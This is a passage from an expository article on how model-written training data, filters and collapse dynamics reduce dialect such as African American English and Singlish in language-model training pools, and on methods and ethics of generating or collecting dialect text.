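Now suppose that developers also collect fresh human text with a dialect share of *h* in each round, and that this text makes up the whole human-written part of the pool. The new share is then (1 − s) × h + s × r × d, and it settles where a further round no longer changes it:

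final d = (1 − s) × h / (1 − s × r)

In the example, *d* and *h* are both 1%, and *s* is 0.3, roughly the share of model-written text in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC. The two values for *r* come from Kou and colleagues, who compared the rate of AAE features in OLMo-2-7B's replies with the rate in authentic text. *r* was 0.009 by default and 0.567 when the prompt requested the user's variety. Replies to users are only a stand-in for the text a generator would write for a training set.

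| Retention | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Final share with fresh human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 (default) | 0.70% | 0.49% | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.70% |
| 0.567 (on request) | 0.87% | 0.76% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.84% |

Without fresh human text, the default setting halves the dialect share about every two rounds. By comparison, chance reduced diversity by only 5% in five generations in the example of *eat* and *eats*.

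Adding fresh human text stops the decline. Under the default setting, the dialect share falls to 0.70% after one round and stays there. Even a generator that wrote no dialect could not push the share lower, because 70% of the pool is still human text. The final share depends mainly on how much model text developers use. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* suggests capping synthetic text in large dialect resources at, for example, 20%. With that cap and the default retention, the dialect share would settle at 0.80%.

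Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, derived the same relationship for any rare group in a training set with a fixed quota of fresh real data. On average, the group's shortfall in the next training set equals the share of synthetic data multiplied by the group's shortfall in the previous model's output. Their formula also has a term for noise they added to some generated examples. They tested their method on artificial data and images, not language.

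### Adding a filter

A filter can be included with one more number, *f*, the rate at which dialect text passes the filter relative to other text. C4's list of banned words removed about 37% of the documents labelled AAE and 8% of all documents, so *f* is 0.63 / 0.92, or 0.68. If developers apply such a filter to the fresh human text, the dialect share in that text drops from *h* to about f × h, and the final share becomes:

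final d = f × (1 − s) × h / (1 − s × r)

The two losses multiply, so the generator lowers the dialect share by the same fraction however much the filter removes. With the default retention, the filter and the generator together reduce the dialect share from 1% to 0.48%. The generator alone would reduce it to 0.70%, and the filter alone to 0.68%.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The model uses a single constant for retention, but retention probably differs between dialect features. One reason to expect this is that in Liu's experiment, some features of standard writing spread while others nearly vanished. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting model-written text in training data, earlier theoretical research found that collapse cuts off the rarest part of a distribution instead of thinning it evenly. A pool could therefore keep half of its dialect overall and still lose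 its rarest constructions completely.

Retention may also fall over time, since each new generator learns from a pool with less dialect. This hardly matters for the default setting, where retention is already close to zero, at 0.009. But if retention started at the higher value of 0.567 and halved in each round, five rounds without fresh human text would leave 0.26% instead of 0.50%.

Counting dialect features can also miss changes in what the dialect is like. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in an experiment with pictures of clothing. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

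Another assumption is that the generator's input contains the same share of dialect as the whole pool. This is reasonable when a model rewrites a random sample of web pages. But developers may choose to rewrite messy pages, which could contain more dialect than average. If the replaced pages had twice the average share, the first round would leave 0.41% dialect instead of 0.70%.

When a model answers questions or writes about a list of topics, the prompts may contain no dialect, so there is nothing to retain. The preference prompts that Kou and colleagues searched contained almost none. The retention of 0.567 applies only if someone asks for the dialect. To keep AAE at 1% of the model-written text, developers would have to request it in about 1.8% of their prompts (1% / 0.567), and the results would have to be good enough to use.

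The most doubtful assumption is that people wrote all of the fresh human text. If a fifth of the text that developers collect as human writing comes from chatbots with the same retention, the true share of model text is 44% instead of 30%, and with the default retention the dialect share settles at 0.56% instead of 0.70%. *SynthSentry* notes that the earlier experiments on collapse offer no method for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Shumailov and colleagues also find it unclear how to track model-written text on a large scale, and suggest that developers share information about where text comes from. People who use chatbots to polish their own messages would also lower *h*, even though no detector should count those messages as entirely model-written.

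### Keeping the old human text

A common objection to the theory of model collapse is that developers keep their human-written text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training a series of small language models on short stories. The stories each model generated either replaced the previous training set or were added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. When they replaced it, the models' errors on held-out stories grew with each generation, faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When they were added, errors stayed level or fell.

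The researchers explained the difference with a simple statistical model, linear regression, in which each generation adds some random noise. If *c* is the error of the first model, the errors after *m* generations are:

error with replacement = c × m

error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/m²)

After ten generations, the first is 10*c* and the second only 1.55*c*. The second can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.64) times *c*. Under accumulation, the tenth batch of data makes up only a tenth of the training set, so its noise has little influence.

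This noise is random, however, whereas a generator that defaults to Standard English shifts the data in the same direction every time. The experiment with stories also cannot show what happens to dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories at a kindergarten reading level, so those stories probably contained little dialect.

Another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues is more worrying for dialect, because it suggests that a model can avoid collapse and still lose things that are uncommon in its data. They trained models on photographs of celebrities' faces, and accumulation greatly slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include minor details like glasses.

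Later research has not settled how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one study in which errors levelled off even when each model saw only a sample of the accumulated data, and another in which collapse persisted despite a mix of real and synthetic data. The paper suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which regularly adding fresh real data prevented collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports a proof that keeping any fixed fraction of real data in each generation limits how far models can drift from the original distribution.

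Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only steadily worsening errors as collapse, and they found at least four different phenomena that researchers call by that name. Overall error can also stay within a limit while much of the dialect disappears, because dialect is such a small part of the whole. The proof measures drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If dialect falls from 1% to 0.70% of a collection, a 30% loss, and nothing else changes, the divergence is only about 0.0006.

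To model accumulation, suppose that developers keep all their human text, 1% of which is in dialect, and in each round add model-written text equal in amount to the original collection. After five rounds, the pool is six times as large, and the retention model gives a dialect share of 0.17% with the default retention and 0.51% with the higher value. Five rounds of replacement give almost the same shares, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

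When model-written text is added to the training data and no human writing is removed, the amount of dialect stays the same but its share falls sharply. It is unclear whether a model's ability to write a dialect depends more on the amount it sees or on the share. If the share matters, developers can restore it by sampling the human dialect texts more often, provided they have kept track of which texts those are.

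## Getting models to write dialect on purpose

A developer who wants dialect in training data can ask a generator for it or train the generator to write it. Both methods partly work, but the resulting text often distorts the dialect. Researchers can also overestimate how well a method works if they use the same rules to produce the dialect and to grade it.

### Asking for a dialect by name

The simplest method is to instruct the model to write in dialect. Kou and colleagues told three open, preference-tuned models that the user writes in AAE or Singlish and asked them to reply in the same variety. For each dialect feature, the researchers divided its rate in the replies by its rate in authentic text, then averaged the results. A score of 1 means the features are, on average, as common in the replies as in real dialect writing.

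| Dialect and prompt | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-3-7B | Tülu-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE, by default | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| AAE, on request | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.588 |
| Singlish, by default | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Singlish, on request | 0.288 | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Asking OLMo-2-7B to write in AAE made AAE features about 60 times as common in its output. According to the calculation in the previous section, this level of retention slows the decline of dialect but doesn't stop it.

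However, a score of 1 may be the wrong target. The authentic AAE came from tweets and the authentic Singlish from text messages, whereas the models were mostly giving advice and explanations. An AAE speaker explaining how to handle a boss might also use fewer dialect features than in a tweet. The AAE scores are corrected for false alarms, but the correction is based on only seven cases that experts checked. The Singlish scores have no such check.

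The request has to name the dialect. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo-2-7B only to match the user's style and register, its convergence ratio for AAE rose from 0.001 to 0.003. Telling it that it was an assistant from the African American community raised the ratio to 0.008. The effects on British spelling were much larger, with the ratio rising from 0.058 to 0.104 under the style instruction and to 0.136 when the model was told it came from the matching community. A developer who varies the assistant's persona from prompt to prompt may therefore still get almost no AAE.

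### Requested AAE and real AAE

An average score can hide that a model overuses some features and underuses others. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted seven AAE features in text from three models released in 2024: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. They compared this text to 272 interviews with AAE speakers and about 111,000 tweets that an earlier project had identified as probably AAE.

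Each model wrote its own interviews and tweets. The tweet prompt specified AAE. The interview prompt gave the model the role of an African American man or woman from a particular city telling their life story, but did not mention dialect. The table shows the rates of four features per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Text | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ain't* | Interviews | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
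| *ain't* | Tweets | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Negative concord | Interviews | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Negative concord | Tweets | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |
| Habitual *be* | Interviews | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Habitual *be* | Tweets | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Completed *done* | Interviews | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Completed *done* | Tweets | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |

In the interviews, all three models underused negative concord, habitual *be*, and *done*. Gemma and Llama overused *ain't*, probably the feature outsiders know best, while GPT hardly used it. In the tweets, Llama used *ain't* almost four times as often as people did but habitual *be* only a tenth as often. GPT used *ain't* half as often as people did and habitual *be* twice as often.

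How often the models dropped *is* or *are* varied just as much. Llama and GPT left it out of their tweets almost exactly as often as people did, but in the interviews GPT left it out nearly twice as often. The models share no tendency that a developer could correct by asking for a bit more or less dialect.

Models can also use a feature often but in too few contexts. *He*, *she* and *you* were among the ten subjects that people most often combined with habitual *be* in tweets. None of the models used habitual *be* with these three pronouns, although GPT used it after *they* more than people did. A student model trained on GPT's tweets would get many examples of *they be* but none of *she be*.

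The rates for rare features are less certain than they look. Dunlap and McCoy report that their detectors were at least 96% accurate on a small hand-checked sample of interview sentences. But only about three in 1,000 interview sentences contain habitual *be*, so a program that never detected it would be more than 99% accurate. The large differences in common features, such as *ain't* and negative concord, are better evidence.

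### Stereotypes in generated life stories

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews written by each model and found recurring themes. The narrators grew up with one parent in poor neighbourhoods with gangs and drug dealers, and some escaped through basketball or the military. In other passages, narrators expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people. The tweets were mostly free of these stereotypes.

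The models' stories were cheerful in tone. On a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), GPT's sentences averaged 0.26 and the real interviewees' sentences averaged 0.14. A filter for hostile language would therefore probably let the stories through.

The study does not measure how much the models exaggerated these themes, because the researchers did not count how often the real interviewees talked about poverty or crime. The stereotypes may have more to do with race than with dialect, since the interview prompt gave the speaker's race. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described Black people with favourable adjectives when the prompt named their race. A model can evidently describe a group favourably and still give its members the same few life stories.

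### Features to understand and features to write

To avoid caricature, Oh and colleagues asked linguists which features belong in a chatbot's replies. Their DialectLLM dataset covers American, Australian, British, Canadian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English. It treats each country's English as one variety and does not include AAE or Singlish.

The researchers took grammatical features from eWAVE and used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 to find differences in spelling and vocabulary. Linguists who speak the variety then rated how common each feature is. Where no such linguist was available, three other native speakers rated the features instead. The rating determines how often the dataset uses the feature. In British English, for example, *ring* and *call* are both natural, so the rule that replaces *call* with *ring* applies to 60% of dialogues.

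The linguists also judged whether a model should write each feature. They all rated the filler *like*, as in *I am, like, really tired*, as common, but they all said that models should not use it. A model needs to understand such features but not produce them. The linguists ruled out up to 90% of eWAVE's grammatical features for model replies, depending on the variety.

That figure is the highest for any variety. It counts entries in a catalogue of grammar and excludes spelling and vocabulary. A few common features can also account for much of the dialect in a text, so the figure does not mean that replies can be expected to lose 90% of their dialect.

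Other native speakers largely agreed with the linguists. Speakers of six varieties compared replies that used only the approved grammar with replies that used all the grammar common among users. They preferred the approved version in 81% of comparisons and the other version in 4%. Irish speakers preferred the approved version 99% of the time, while Indian speakers preferred it only 53% of the time.

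These judgments apply to an assistant's replies, but training data also includes stories, forum posts and conversations between friends. If developers applied the same list to all generated text, they would remove most of the grammar that people use. DialectLLM avoids this by providing three versions of each dialogue: one with only the spelling and vocabulary of the variety, one that adds the users' grammar, and one that adds only the grammar approved for models. Each of the 3,680 dialogues appears in nine varieties, four lengths and three versions, for a total of about 400,000.

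Models given a list of grammatical rules for the dialect kept reverting to standard grammar, so the researchers had them apply the rules one at a time. The instructions also needed correcting. In an earlier project, a model-written example for a tense rule changed *She visited the museum yesterday* to *She has visited the museum*. Models that followed the example deleted words like *yesterday*, which has nothing to do with the dialect.

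### Gains from training on DialectLLM

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on part of the data. They tested whether the models could identify the variety of a dialogue and choose the reply in the right variety from several options. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on dialogues with a single exchange from about 30% to about 90%. Of the 17 models they tested without fine-tuning, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best averaged around 70%, and none reached 40% on Canadian English.

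The training and test dialogues came from the same pipeline, although the researchers based the two sets on different words. A harder test used natural text from the International Corpus of English, a collection of writing and speech from different countries. Qwen's accuracy at identifying six varieties rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, compared with about 11% for random guessing among the nine options. Some of what the model had learned applied to real text, but much less than the first test suggested.

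Neither test required the models to write anything. Choosing the Nigerian reply from a list is easier than composing one, and a model that can do it may still answer everyone in Standard English. The study therefore shows that the data helps models recognize varieties, but not that it helps models write them.

### When the same rules write and grade the dialect

To measure how well a model writes dialect, a researcher can count the dialect words in its output. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* shows how misleading this can be. The study covers five regional dialects of Korean, and the problem arises in four steps:

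1. The researcher collects words and endings that are typical of each region from real dialect conversations.
2. Rules insert these markers into standard sentences to make synthetic training examples.
3. A model trained on the examples learns to use the markers.
4. A program grades the model's output by counting markers from the same collection.

The rules could produce every marker that the program counted. For the Jeju dialect, for example, all 12,790 markers on the scoring list were among the 13,913 forms that the rules could insert. The model could get a high score by learning the list. Real dialect words missing from the list did not raise the score, which put a model trained on real dialect text at a disadvantage because it had learned many of them.

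The study expresses the value of synthetic data as recovery, the share of the benefit of real data that synthetic data provides:

recovery = (score after synthetic training − score before training) / (score after real training − score before training)

One score measured how well the markers matched the requested region. It was 0.10 before training, 0.59 after training on real dialect and 0.69 after training on synthetic dialect. Synthetic dialect therefore recovered 119% of the gain from real dialect, which would suggest it is the better training data. When the study instead compared the output with sentences by real dialect speakers, recovery was only 72%.

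To test whether the shared list was the cause, the researcher withheld 20% of the markers from the rules, trained a new model and counted only the withheld markers. Recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1% on the score for the overall amount of dialect, and from 101.9% to 25.6% on the score for matching the region. But it rose by two to three percentage points on the three measures that did not use the list: understanding dialect, identifying the region and similarity to real dialect sentences. The model had learned almost none of the dialect words left out of the rules, and the original score could not have shown this.

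A further test left the models and their output alone and changed only the scoring list. The study describes each list by its coverage:

coverage = scoring words that the rules can produce / all scoring words

At 0% coverage, median recovery for the amount of dialect was −55%, meaning the output contained fewer of the scoring words than before training. Recovery was 33% at 50% coverage and 85% at full coverage. Depending on the list, the same text could therefore appear to reduce the amount of dialect or to work nearly as well as real dialect.

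The main comparison used one training run per version, and about a third of the source sentences differed between the versions. No native speakers rated the output. Comparing the output with a single reference sentence also penalizes correct dialect that is worded differently, so 72% is only an approximate measure of the synthetic data's value. Still, the fall from 91.8% to 8.1% is far larger than the differences the study measured between runs.

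Synthetic dialect may help a model understand real speakers even when it is a poor example for writing. The synthetic Korean data recovered about 64% of the gain in comprehension. In *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation*, Mitsumori, Mizumoto and Fujita (2026) had a language model rewrite standard sentences in dialect and a speech program read them aloud in a standard accent. They trained other models on these recordings and tested how well those models translated real dialect speech into English. Compared with the same amount of synthetic standard speech, the recordings improved translation scores by about 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for Japanese and German, but did not help with Chinese.

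### Rewarding dialect in preference tuning

Preference tuning could teach a model to write dialect if the preferred replies contained it. Kou and colleagues tried this by repeating OLMo-2-1B's DPO training with added pairs in which an AAE or Singlish version of a reply was preferred to the standard version. As in the Korean study, they used rules to produce the dialect versions.

Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the data, had no clear effect. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model adapted more to dialect users in all four training runs. But it also began to use dialect with people who wrote in Standard English, adding between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words. In one run, its Singlish replies had more than nine times as many dialect features as the users' own messages.

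Kou and colleagues then designed calibrated accommodation pairs (CAP), which reward a model for using about as much dialect as the user. CAP has three types of pairs:

| Share of pairs | User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Standard English |
| A quarter | Dialect | About as much dialect as the user | Dialect throughout |
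| A quarter | Standard English | Standard English | Dialect throughout |

Suppose an AAE speaker uses a few dialect features and the model's reply in Standard English is *That isn't a problem. You don't have to buy any tickets.* The preferred version might be *That ain't a problem. You don't have to buy any tickets.* The version with dialect throughout might be *That ain't a problem. You ain't gotta buy no tickets.* All three are acceptable to some English speakers, so the pairs teach the model when to use each version rather than which one is correct.

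The researchers set five requirements before they saw any results. They compared CAP with a control version of the model trained only on standard replies, and with the earlier one-sided pairs, in which the dialect reply was always the preferred one.

| Requirement | Result for OLMo-2-1B | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on features absent from the pairs is at least 0.02 above the control | 0.173 above | Yes |
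| The amount of dialect is closer to the user's than with one-sided pairs | AAE: 0.17 of the user's density, against 0.18; Singlish: 0.79, against 2.59 | No |
| Replies follow changes in the user's dialect density more than with one-sided pairs | Slope of 0.19, against 3.61 | No |
| Instruction following does not drop by more than two points | 2.1 points higher, within the range of chance | Yes |
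| No extra dialect when the user asks for Standard English | 0.68 extra features per 100 words | No |

The gain of 0.173 means that the difference between replies to dialect and standard requests grew by about 17% of the difference between the requests. It was measured on dialect features that were not in the training pairs, which guards against the fault in the Korean study. Convergence also rose by 0.150 for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which were not in the pairs either. The test requests contained the dialect features being tested, so the model may have picked them up from the user, though phrases copied from the request did not count.

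The requirement on changes in density was poorly designed, because the one-sided pairs got their high slope of 3.61 by exaggerating. The ideal slope is 1. CAP's 0.19 is well below that, but a slope above 3.61 would have been worse. The low density of AAE is a more serious failure than missing this requirement. The dialect in replies to people who had explicitly asked for Standard English is also more serious, since a user's choice ought to override any default.

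CAP's main advantage is that it avoids overusing dialect. The one-sided pairs had gained only 0.043, but they came from an older program with a formatting problem. When the researchers rebuilt them with CAP's program, the gain was 0.201, slightly more than CAP's. But the rebuilt pairs also led to Singlish replies with ten times the user's density of dialect features. For Standard English users, they added 0.378 dialect features per 100 words, while CAP added almost none.

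Without the pairs that reject exaggerated dialect, the gain rose to 0.583, but users who asked for Standard English got 7.36 extra dialect features per 100 words. Without the pairs for Standard English users, the gain fell to 0.008. This is surprising because the preferred reply in those pairs is always in Standard English. The contrast between the two kinds of users may teach the model to respond to dialect.

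In one run, the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the matched replies before DPO, but convergence did not improve. The DPO stage used only standard replies, so it may have undone what the model had learned.

On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain from CAP was only 0.017, just under the required 0.02, while the gain from the one-sided pairs was 0.154. Model size may not be the reason, because the researchers also used a different training method that changed only a small set of added weights. Good results on one model with a billion parameters are not enough to recommend CAP for larger ones.

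Even a perfect version of CAP would add little dialect to most synthetic training data. Developers write nearly all their prompts in Standard English, and CAP teaches a model to answer those prompts in Standard English. Like activation steering, it would help mainly when the input already contains dialect, for example when a model replies to AAE speakers or continues their text. To get dialect from a Standard English prompt, a developer would still have to name the dialect.

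### Collecting human dialect text

Text by dialect speakers avoids many of these problems, and a fairly small amount may be enough to help. In the Korean study, a model trained on 8,600 real examples did better than one trained on 26,600 synthetic examples at understanding, identifying and writing dialect, by measures that did not use the marker list:

| Measure | 8,600 real examples | 26,600 synthetic examples |
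|---|---|---|
| Understanding dialect | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| Identifying the region | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Writing dialect, compared with real sentences | 64.2 | 59.0 |

The first and third measures are similarity scores from 0 to 100. The real examples had an advantage because the test sentences came from the same collection of conversations. They also cost far more to produce, because people had to record, transcribe and translate those conversations.

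Chat logs are a poor source of dialect text. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the English conversations in a large public collection of ChatGPT logs, or roughly 200 of 162,842, open with a message containing one of the AAE features they looked for. Interviews, text messages and social media contain much more dialect, but the people speaking or writing were usually addressing a researcher, a friend or their followers, and did not necessarily expect a model to learn from their words.

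Permission to use a collection does not establish that the speakers consented. Kou and colleagues used AAE tweets with no stated licence, so instead of redistributing the tweets, they provide programs that rebuild their test data from the original source. This protects the text from further copying, but it does not show whether the people who wrote the tweets would agree to have a model imitate them.

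The provider of the Korean conversations sets clearer limits. Researchers may release models trained on the data, but not the conversations or lists of dialect words extracted from them. These rules make it harder for outsiders to check results, so the Korean study published coded identifiers that let anyone with a licensed copy reconstruct the test. The rules, set by the provider rather than the dialect speakers, also protect the recordings more than the dialect itself, because researchers can still release a model that imitates the speakers.

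Dunlap and McCoy question whether developers should build models that imitate African American speech at all. They point to concerns that companies profit from the work of Black artists without credit or payment. Better training data would not resolve this objection and might even strengthen it, since a company could then sell a convincing AAE voice without involving any AAE speakers.

Community control would let dialect speakers decide how their text and recordings are used. An organization of speakers could, for instance, allow developers to use recordings to improve speech recognition but not to generate dialect. Oh and colleagues distinguish individual features that a model should understand from those it should write, and this rule would apply the same distinction to whole collections. Contributors could also receive payment and a right to withdraw, but they would have to withdraw before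 training because removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

Deciding who can represent a dialect's speakers would be hard. Oh and colleagues relied on very few people for each variety. Their three Nigerian annotators came from different ethnic groups, but that still leaves out most of the country's communities. AAE speakers also disagree about whether chatbots should use their dialect. A community organization could set rules for a particular collection, but it could not consent on behalf of everyone who speaks the dialect.

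Developers who have permission to use dialect text can keep it out of rephrasing, exempt it from quality filters that wrongly treat dialect as errors, and include it more often in the training mixture. These steps all depend on labels that record who wrote each text. Kou and colleagues label their synthetic dialect as synthetic, which should be standard practice. When native speakers checked a set of AAE texts in C4, they judged about half unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Real examples are already hard to find, and unlabelled synthetic dialect would make them harder to find.
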